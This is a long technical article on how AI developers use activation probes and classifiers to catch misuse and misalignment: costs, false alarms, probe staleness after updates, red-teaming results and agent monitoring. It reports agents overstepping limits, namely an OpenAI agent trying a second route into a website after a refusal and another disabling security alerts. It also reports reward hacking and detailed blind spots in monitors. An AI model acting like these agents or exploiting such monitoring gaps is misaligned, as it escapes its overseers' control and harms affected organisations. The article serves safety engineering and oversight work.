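Combining two monitors helps most when they fail on different exchanges. Suppose each misses 20% of attacks, and the service raises an alarm if either one flags the exchange. The pair misses 4% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but still misses 20% if both miss the same attacks.

The same holds for averaging scores. Suppose harmful exchanges score 2 points higher on average than harmless ones, and each monitor's score contains normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors of the two monitors have correlation r, the error in their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + r)/2). At a false positive rate of 1%, a single monitor catches about 37% of harmful exchanges. Averaging two monitors catches 69% if their errors are independent, but only 39% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

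Correlated errors can also make a one-threshold cascade much less effective. The example at the start of this section assumed that the second monitor would also flag 0.5% of the probe's false alarms. A monitor that flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic might do much worse on these exchanges, because the probe selected them for looking harmful. If both monitors react to the same technical vocabulary, the second might flag 20% of the false alarms, leaving 20,000 instead of 500. A developer should therefore measure the second monitor's error rate on exchanges that the probe has flagged.

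Probes and text classifiers seem to differ enough that combining them helps. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, adding the fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B monitor to the probe improved results, even though the monitor alone did worse than the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that averaging the scores of Anthropic's probe and its Haiku 4.5 text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. Averaging the scores of two text classifiers gave only a modest gain and used more compute.

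The researchers attribute this to the lower correlation between the probe's scores and the classifier's. That evidence is indirect, since two excellent monitors would have highly correlated scores simply because both are right. The improvement from averaging is more convincing. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested the combination on, but equal weights worked almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

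### How Anthropic reduced the cost of its safeguards

Anthropic reached its current design in several steps. After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues proposed a system for deployment that increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation than running the model alone. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

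Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Some harmful responses looked harmless without the user's request. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the user's input first and then reads the input and response together while the model is still writing. This classifier used about 50% more compute than the previous system, because a model the size of Claude Haiku replaced the smaller one that had read the outputs.

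The next system was a cascade of two text classifiers. The second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about one third as large and expensive. The researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the formula gives

expected cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

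The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the paper's figure. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of this reduction came from the newer Haiku classifier and software improvements, which had already cut the second stage's compute to about a third. By the formula, the cascade should then have reduced compute by another factor of 2.3, for a total of about 7 rather than 5.4, so the published figures are not exactly consistent.

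The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so a better second stage could no longer save much. The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. This cuts the expected cost from 0.433 to about 0.055 units, a factor of 7.9, in line with the paper's figure of roughly 8. If the probe had escalated 10% of traffic, as the previous first stage did, the factor would have been only 4.3.

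The classifier's verdict does not replace the probe's. For an escalated exchange, the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a raw score of +2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the system would let the exchange pass. If the classifier's score were −2 instead, the final score would be +0.2 and the system would refuse. The system gets the benefit of averaging for suspicious exchanges without running the classifier on the rest.

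The table compares the four systems, with costs relative to Anthropic's implementation of the original design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of the red-teamers' target questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
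| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% in computation.

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which runs a monitor on real traffic without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. If harm is as rare as in the example at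 the start of this section, nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes.

The paper's comparison of this 0.05% with the original 0.38% exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 additional refusals, and the classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic later measured the original design on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%. By that measure, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, a much smaller improvement than its reduction in cost. It also refused more traffic than either of the two systems immediately before it.

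### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a subject. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As in Anthropic's comparison of monitors, a language model graded the answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

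In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system, people found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weak evidence that it is harder to defeat than the earlier ones.

The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the original design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. At the exchange classifier's rate, the chance would be about 48%, so it is hard to distinguish the final system from the exchange classifier with these data.

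The conditions also changed between tests. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with grading lists. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. The four systems also guarded different Claude models. The researchers think this matters little because earlier evidence suggests that the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is.

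The grading also adds uncertainty. In the programme that Sharma and colleagues ran on the original prototype, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading by collecting points with long answers or harmless-sounding versions of the questions. A high score therefore did not always mean that the model had given dangerous help.

The cascade of two text classifiers gives reason for caution about the final system. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for that cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no comparable outside success against the final system, but 1,736 hours of paid searching do not rule one out.

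## Running misuse probes in a live service

When a probe raises an alarm, the service has to respond, usually while a user waits for an answer. It can log the exchange, pause the answer, switch to a weaker model or refuse to continue. Operators also have to maintain the probe, because even a small update to the model can multiply false alarms.

### One request from prompt to answer

When a user asks a chatbot about a security flaw, for example, the probe scores the prompt before the first word of the answer appears. If the score is above the threshold, the service can refuse at once.

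Suppose the score is low and the model starts to answer. The service streams each token to the user as the probe scores it and updates a running score, an exponential moving average that gives the newest token a weight of one eighth. The alarm threshold is +2. The running score is −3 when the answer turns into attack instructions, and each token of the instructions has a raw score of +5. The running score reaches 1.9 after seven tokens and 2.3 after eight, so the eighth token triggers the alarm. At 50 tokens a second, the alarm comes 0.16 seconds after the instructions begin.

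By then the user may have seen the first seven tokens. The service could hold back the latest ten tokens at all times, which would delay every answer by 0.2 seconds.

OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring for what it calls higher-risk use cases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These are the two more capable of the three models it released in July 2026. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the stream resumes.

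A second system scans messages in all conversations. Its first tier consists of fast classifiers that need only detect whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, some of these classifiers read activations. If any classifier flags the message, a language model trained to reason about safety policy classifies the response's content and blocks high-risk responses.

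### What each response costs a harmless user

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Later misuse, if reviewers notice a pattern | Loss of privacy |
| Pause and check | The rest of a harmful answer | A delay |
| Switch to a weaker model | Use of the stronger model's dangerous abilities | A worse answer |
| Block | The rest of a harmful answer | No answer, or only part of one |
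| Restrict the account | Further attempts from that account | Loss of some or all access |

A short pause hardly matters in a chat, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task. If each of 200 calls had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless tasks would pause at least once. If the second check wrongly confirmed 0.5% of those alarms, the service would block about 1% of harmless tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users of GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, that safety checks may interrupt long-running agents and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

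Switching to a weaker model still gives a harmless user some help, but it is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch. Switches in the remaining sessions could still affect many people. If a typical session had 20 exchanges with independent chances of a switch, a switch in 5% of sessions would correspond to a switch in about 0.26% of exchanges.

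Some of these switches were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later received a normal answer. Anthropic deliberately accepts some such errors through the safety margin described earlier, which it made wider for Fable than for previous models.

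Safeguards against misuse can block much more legitimate work for people who defend computer systems than for the average user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to write proof-of-concept exploits, small attacks that show whether a vulnerability is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders. Both the model's own refusals and the monitors lowered the first figure, so the probes may account for little of the difference.

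Restricting an account can stop a user who keeps rephrasing a request until it passes. OpenAI may send suspicious accounts for further automated or human review, then apply stricter limits or ban them. Many end users may share one business customer's account, so OpenAI lets the business attach an identifier to each user's requests so that one person can be restricted without cutting off everyone else.

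### What developers say they run

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini, but Google has published little about that deployment. They leave probes on outputs to future work. The paper's error rates come from prepared test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes stop attacks or inconvenience users. The researchers also acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

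OpenAI gives more detail about how its monitors fit together and how well the combined system works. On a deliberately difficult test set, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The company reports recall separately for prompts and generated answers:

| Subject | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
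| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the three figures cover the same set of cases, checking prompts as well as answers adds 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity, which would mean that the prompt and answer checks in cybersecurity mostly miss the same cases. The figures don't include a false positive rate, and they don't separate the activation classifiers' results from those of the older classifiers and the safety reasoner.

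OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This figure covers all the safeguards, including the classifiers that don't read activations. If OpenAI measured both generations on the same activity, the old safeguards blocked at most about 10% of it. The improvement could come from better detection, a stricter policy, or both. The figure is also weak evidence of accuracy, because "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate security work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

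OpenAI kept the same arrangement of activation classifiers, second check and safety reasoner for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and made its main changes elsewhere. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks better, and on the company's cyber tests the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave its monitors more context about high-risk users and made the model refuse a broader range of those users' requests. It added a separate system that checks the model's reasoning and tool use for misaligned actions.

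OpenAI says the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 namesakes, so presumably GPT-6 Sol has activation classifiers and GPT-6 Luna does not.

Public information about Anthropic's use of probes since January 2026 is less specific. Its January paper measured a system combining a probe with a text classifier on real traffic, but only in shadow mode. Fortune later reported that Anthropic was deploying probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag misuse as the model generated its answers, and was expanding its ability to block traffic (*Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*). In June, Understanding AI reported that Anthropic had introduced its current, cheaper filtering system earlier in the year.

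The evidence supports only the claim that Anthropic has used probes in production on at least one model since the January paper appeared. Neither report establishes that the paper's system now protects every Claude model. Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model and doesn't specify whether they read activations.

### What outside testers found

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's complete safeguards, and OpenAI has published summaries of their results. None of these tests isolates the contribution of the probes.

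The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact policy, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

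OpenAI's own automated search found a universal jailbreak that let the model solve 10% of a set of cyber tasks. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the model solved none of them under the same attack. This shows that OpenAI blocked a known attack, but the institute's findings are better evidence about attacks that OpenAI has not yet seen.

For Astra, four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured how well the safeguards separate harmful from harmless biology requests:

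| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra refused more harmful requests, but also nearly five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio counted evasive answers from the model and blocks by the monitors as refusals. Both models had activation classifiers, so the change may come mainly from Astra's training.

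### Why model updates make probes stale

A probe becomes stale when a change to the model makes the probe's learned weights or threshold unsuitable. An entirely new model needs a new probe, and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. A developer might expect the old probe to keep working after a smaller update.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes still work after a model is updated. He trained linear probes for four tasks on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

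| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes whose AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness probes and 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger loss of recall. Across all updates, the median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

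*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests lowered ordinary probes' AUROC by roughly 0.08 to 0.10, while quantization alone lowered it much less. Safety training can therefore make a monitor less accurate.

When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models' activations, the probes recovered most of their lost performance. The information they needed was usually still present in the activations, but in a different direction.

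### A stable AUROC with far more false alarms

After a model update, a probe can keep the same AUROC but raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose the raw scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm. An update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and about 15% of harmless texts trigger an alarm.

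Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept the probes' weights and thresholds fixed across 16 updates to public models. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in one group and two of nine in another. It fell by at least half in one test in the second group. The groups differed in both the kinds of update and the format of the prompts, so the study doesn't establish which kinds of update are safest.

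In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a cascade using this probe would escalate about 1.5 million instead of 100,000. The second monitor would need 15 times as much computation, or the service would have to leave alarms unchecked. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, and none of the probes counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

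### Repairing a stale probe

The easiest repair is to change the threshold, which requires no new labels. Engineers run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim found that this method returned the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests in the first group.

The stored set of harmless prompts has to be large enough to set the threshold reliably. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on about the ten highest scores, so the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The prompts also have to resemble current traffic. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which a similar repair worked only when the harmless texts came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

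Duan recommends realignment when a probe has become worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless texts, which a new threshold can't fix. Engineers run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and learn a mapping between the two sets of activations, which lets the old probe work with the new model. In his test, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it. However, he counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, so a repaired probe could still be a poor monitor.

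Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim tried two ways of learning the mapping, each in 27 tests. The false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one method and in 13 tests of the other. Engineers should therefore set the threshold again after realigning a probe. If recall on labelled attacks remains low, the probe needs retraining.

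These studies used open models and simple linear probes, so the exact rates may not apply to Gemini, GPT or Claude. But they give developers good reason to test a probe after every fine-tuning update, even one meant only to improve refusals.

### Testing and watching a live probe

Engineers can first test a new probe in shadow mode, where it runs on real traffic without interrupting users, as Anthropic did. Running the old and new probes side by side shows which exchanges would change from allowed to blocked, so reviewers can concentrate on those. However, a shadow test can't show how users will respond to blocking. Some will rephrase their requests, which will change the traffic the probe has to classify.

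OpenAI uses a related test before it releases a new model. It has the new model regenerate the last response in past conversations, then estimates how often the new responses violate its policies. Engineers could run a retrained probe on the same responses to estimate its flag rate before launch.

When harm is rare, the flag rate after launch is close to the false positive rate, so a rise in it gives early warning of more false alarms. A probe that normally flags 1% of exchanges would flag about 100 in every 10,000, give or take 10 by chance. If an update doubled the rate, the jump to 200 would be obvious almost immediately. To tell whether the model or the traffic has changed, engineers can run the stored harmless prompts again. If the scores on those prompts have also moved, the model has changed.

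A probe can start missing many more attacks without a noticeable change in its flag rate. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million, and the probe raises about 100,000 alarms in total. If its recall falls from 90% to 45%, the number of alarms falls by only 45, which is too little to notice. Engineers therefore need to test the probe regularly on a fixed collection of labelled attacks and add new ones as investigators find them.

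Operators can also review a random sample of the traffic that the probe didn't flag. This can reveal a common kind of misuse that the probe overlooks, but it often misses rare attacks. If the probe missed ten exchanges out of 10 million, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Even if a perfect reviewer found nothing in that sample, the 10 million exchanges could still contain up to about 300 missed attacks at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling more heavily just below the probe's threshold should find more of them, but some random checks are still needed to find attacks that score very low.

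### Privacy of flagged text

A service could log only a probe's scores, but reviewers need the text to check whether an alarm was correct. Engineers also need examples of mistakes to improve the probe, and stored prompts to test it after an update. Keeping this text longer makes maintenance easier but exposes more of users' conversations to staff or a data breach.

Developers have made different choices about retaining user data. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI promises some customers that it will retain none of their data, and it runs its separate monitor for misaligned actions without breaking that promise. As a result, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why that monitor stopped a conversation.

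Privacy rules also affect which mistakes developers can find. OpenAI's test on past ChatGPT conversations included only those from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. If people who opt out ask different questions, the test could give a wrong estimate of how often the safeguards will interrupt them. Developers of a service that keeps no text can still run a new probe in shadow mode, but they can't later read the exchanges that the old and new probes scored differently.

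## Monitoring the actions of agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps before a person checks its work. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that tools for editing files, running code or making payments grew from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

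A misuse probe checks what a user asks for and what the model answers. A developer monitoring an agent also needs to detect harmful actions that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. In limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories (the sequences of steps an agent takes) before restoring it.

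### Harm that no single step shows

An OpenAI agent had the task of summarising public data on medical spending. When it couldn't get into Australia's Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Either request might have looked ordinary on its own. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, argues in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that the monitoring system should have treated a new attempt after a refusal as a warning sign.

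Even when the harmful act is a single command, a monitor may need context from much earlier in the session to judge it. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included monitoring notifications. A monitor that saw only the command could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood the user or had been told to disable the alerts.

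A probe that scores each step can use some of the agent's history, because the activations at step 40 reflect steps 1 to 39 if those steps are still in the agent's context (the text the model can currently read). But a long-running agent periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary to make room, and a refusal omitted from the summary can no longer influence the activations. Coordination between agents is harder to detect because each agent has its own activations, and no single agent's activations may contain the whole plan.

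A monitor can also combine weak evidence from many steps. Suppose the scores of harmless steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every step of a harmful session scores 0.2 higher on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches less than 2% of the harmful steps. If the random errors of different steps are independent, the average score over 500 steps has a standard deviation of 0.045. A threshold on that average catches 98% of harmful sessions at the same false positive rate.

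Averaging works far less well if the errors within a session are correlated. For instance, legitimate security work might raise every score in a session. If such differences between sessions also have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging over 500 steps can't remove them, and recall falls from 98% to about 9%. Averaging is also slow, because even with independent errors the monitor needs about 136 steps to catch half of the harmful sessions at a 1% false positive rate.

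### Stopping an action before it runs

An agent's model writes each tool call as text, and other software executes the call once it is complete. A probe can score the tokens as the model writes them, so the system can hold a suspicious call before it runs.

Checking every call with a language-model monitor would be slow. If each check took three seconds, a 500-step session would take 25 minutes longer. If a probe screened the calls and passed 1% of them to the language model, the delay would be about 15 seconds.

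Many monitors run alongside the agent or after it finishes. Tarre described OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026 as reviewing sessions only after they had ended. If an agent acts every ten seconds, an alarm that arrives 15 minutes late leaves time for 90 more actions. The operator may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back a password the agent has sent to someone else.

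Late discovery can also be expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations and has been searching its records to find out how far its agents' unauthorised access went, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### How false alarms add up

Each step gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If a harmless session has n steps, and each has an independent chance p of an alarm, then

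chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent across steps, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step has a 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session of 500 steps. A service that ran 10,000 harmless sessions of this length a day and interrupted each one that raised an alarm would interrupt about 3,900 of them.

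To keep the false-alarm rate for whole sessions of 500 steps at 1%, the developer needs a per-step rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/500), or about 0.002%, which is roughly one false alarm per 50,000 steps.

Real steps aren't independent, so the true session rate could be far from 39%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of activation monitors for agents, gives a range of p to n × p, here 0.1% to 50%, when nothing is assumed about how the alarms are related. Suppose false alarms come in groups of 20 because an unusual task keeps triggering the probe. Sessions still average half a false alarm each, but only one session in 40 has any.

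A developer can't predict how many sessions the monitor will interrupt from a per-step false-positive rate alone, however precisely it is measured, because the scores of steps within a session may be correlated. Engineers instead record the highest score in each harmless session and set the threshold using those maximum scores, which already include the effect of any correlation.

The number of independent sessions then limits how low a false positive rate the engineers can promise. If they set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless sessions, the chance that its actual false positive rate is above 5% is at most 0.95^m. With 59 sessions this chance is under 5%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. For the same confidence, they need 299 sessions to promise a rate of at most 1%, and 2,995 to promise at most 0.1%. These limits hold only if new sessions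 resemble those used to set the threshold.

### Why a high AUROC doesn't make a usable alarm

Gao applied this reasoning to four prediction tasks. For each task, he used separate data to choose thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep false alarms to at most 5% or 10%. He then measured how many harmful cases each threshold caught and how many harmless ones it flagged.

Two of the tasks involved agents. The first used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page. A probe was meant to predict whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions, based on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, just after the agent received them. The second used ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates business software through a browser. There the probe was meant to predict from the activations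 before each action whether the agent would fail at the task.

The other two tasks were recognising the high-stakes messages from McKenzie and colleagues' study and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. The table shows results for a monitor that combined the probe with features of the visible text. For every task except the high-stakes one, those features included forecasts from a larger Qwen model.

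| Task | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 0.7% and 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 2.4% and 9.1% |
| Prompt injection | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 0% and 20% |
| Browser tasks | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold | Not measurable |

The clearest failure was a different probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt. Its AUROC on individual AgentDojo attempts was 0.92, high enough for a paper to report as a success. Yet of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out an attack, it caught none at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit.

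The thresholds also failed to transfer. On AgentDojo, a probe that read only the last token of the prompt flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 19%, at a threshold meant to flag at most 10%. Gao calculates that so many false alarms would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time if the test cases came from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets evidently came from different populations, even though both were drawn from the same benchmark. The difference could be larger when a company sets a threshold on one team's agents and applies it to another's.

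In the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds, and even the 10% limit requires 29. He therefore left the monitor switched off, so it raised no alarms at all, and he warns against counting the absence of false alarms as a success.

A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. At the 5% limit, a monitor using only the visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases. Both false alarms were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the monitor flagged 14% of harmless cases.

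Probes could still be useful for agents despite these results. Adding the probe to a simple text monitor raised the share of high-stakes messages caught at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%, and improved the prediction of refusals from 61% to 72%. On AgentDojo, though, adding the probe gave no improvement at either limit.

Some of the poor results reflect how Gao designed the test. He had only 69 harmless cases to set the thresholds for high-stakes messages, so he needed a very strict threshold to meet the 5% limit with 95% confidence. The combined monitor then flagged under 1% of harmless messages. With more data, he could have lowered the threshold and probably caught more high-stakes messages within the same limit.

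He also made the AgentDojo test hard by treating ten runs of the agent as one case and counting a false alarm if any harmless run triggered the monitor. This suits a system that retries failed tasks, but most users run a task once. When Gao repeated the analysis with one run per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 attacks at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 before. The numbers are small and the set of cases also changed, but the difference shows how much a monitor's score can depend on what its developer counts as one case.

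The AgentDojo test also had only 38 attack cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it covered one small model and one kind of attack. It is good evidence that a probe can fail as an alarm despite a good AUROC, but it gives little indication of how often alarms fail. Gao does not claim that probes on larger models would do as badly.

Training a probe for the false positive rates at which it will operate can improve it. Gao tried this on the refusal task by rewarding good ranking only at false positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share caught at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would therefore have rejected the probe that worked better at that limit. However, a similar probe for the 5% limit did worse than the original, and Gao had seen the test results before he tried either, so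 he treats the finding as exploratory.

### Goodfire's figures on reward hacking

Goodfire's probes also monitor what a model does during a task. They are designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the task's scoring. Press summaries of Goodfire's October 2026 tests on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, give two different results: 93% detection with 5.5% false alarms, and 94% detection with 8.7% false alarms.

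This difference could come from a lower threshold on the same probe, a different probe, or a different set of tasks. In the second result, detection is one percentage point higher and false alarms are 58% higher, so the two results are not interchangeable. Both are a vendor's own figures.

If the rates are for whole attempts at a task and the model cheats in one attempt in five, 81% of the alarms at the first setting are correct, which would be useful to a team looking for faults in its training tasks. If the model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, fewer than 2% are correct. If the 5.5% false-alarm rate were instead for single steps, 94% of harmless 50-step attempts would trigger at least one alarm, assuming false alarms are independent across steps.

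### OpenAI's four layers

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its most capable models for misalignment. The system has four layers, and each examines fewer cases in more detail than the one before.

| Layer | Monitor | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The agent's activations |
| 1 | Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
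| 2 | Investigating agent | Earlier transcripts, and code it runs in an isolated environment |
| 3 | Automated investigation, then human responders | Transcripts, network logs, other system records and past incidents |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. In case the probes miss something, the reviewing model also reads a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.

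Random sampling is a good way to find a recurring fault but a poor defence against a single serious one. Suppose the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, and the system independently samples each occurrence for review with a probability of 5%. A single occurrence then has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, but the chance that the reviewer has seen at least one rises to 51% after 14 occurrences and 90% after 45. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem when it sees it.

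At Layer 2, OpenAI uses separate security and alignment investigators. The security investigators look for cases that need a response, such as an agent that has left its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it). The alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal use of the coding agent Codex. It can use facts that a probe cannot, since activations contain no information beyond the model's input. If an agent's command opens a connection to an outside server and nothing in the agent's context records it, the network logs may show the connection, but the activations and the transcript will not.

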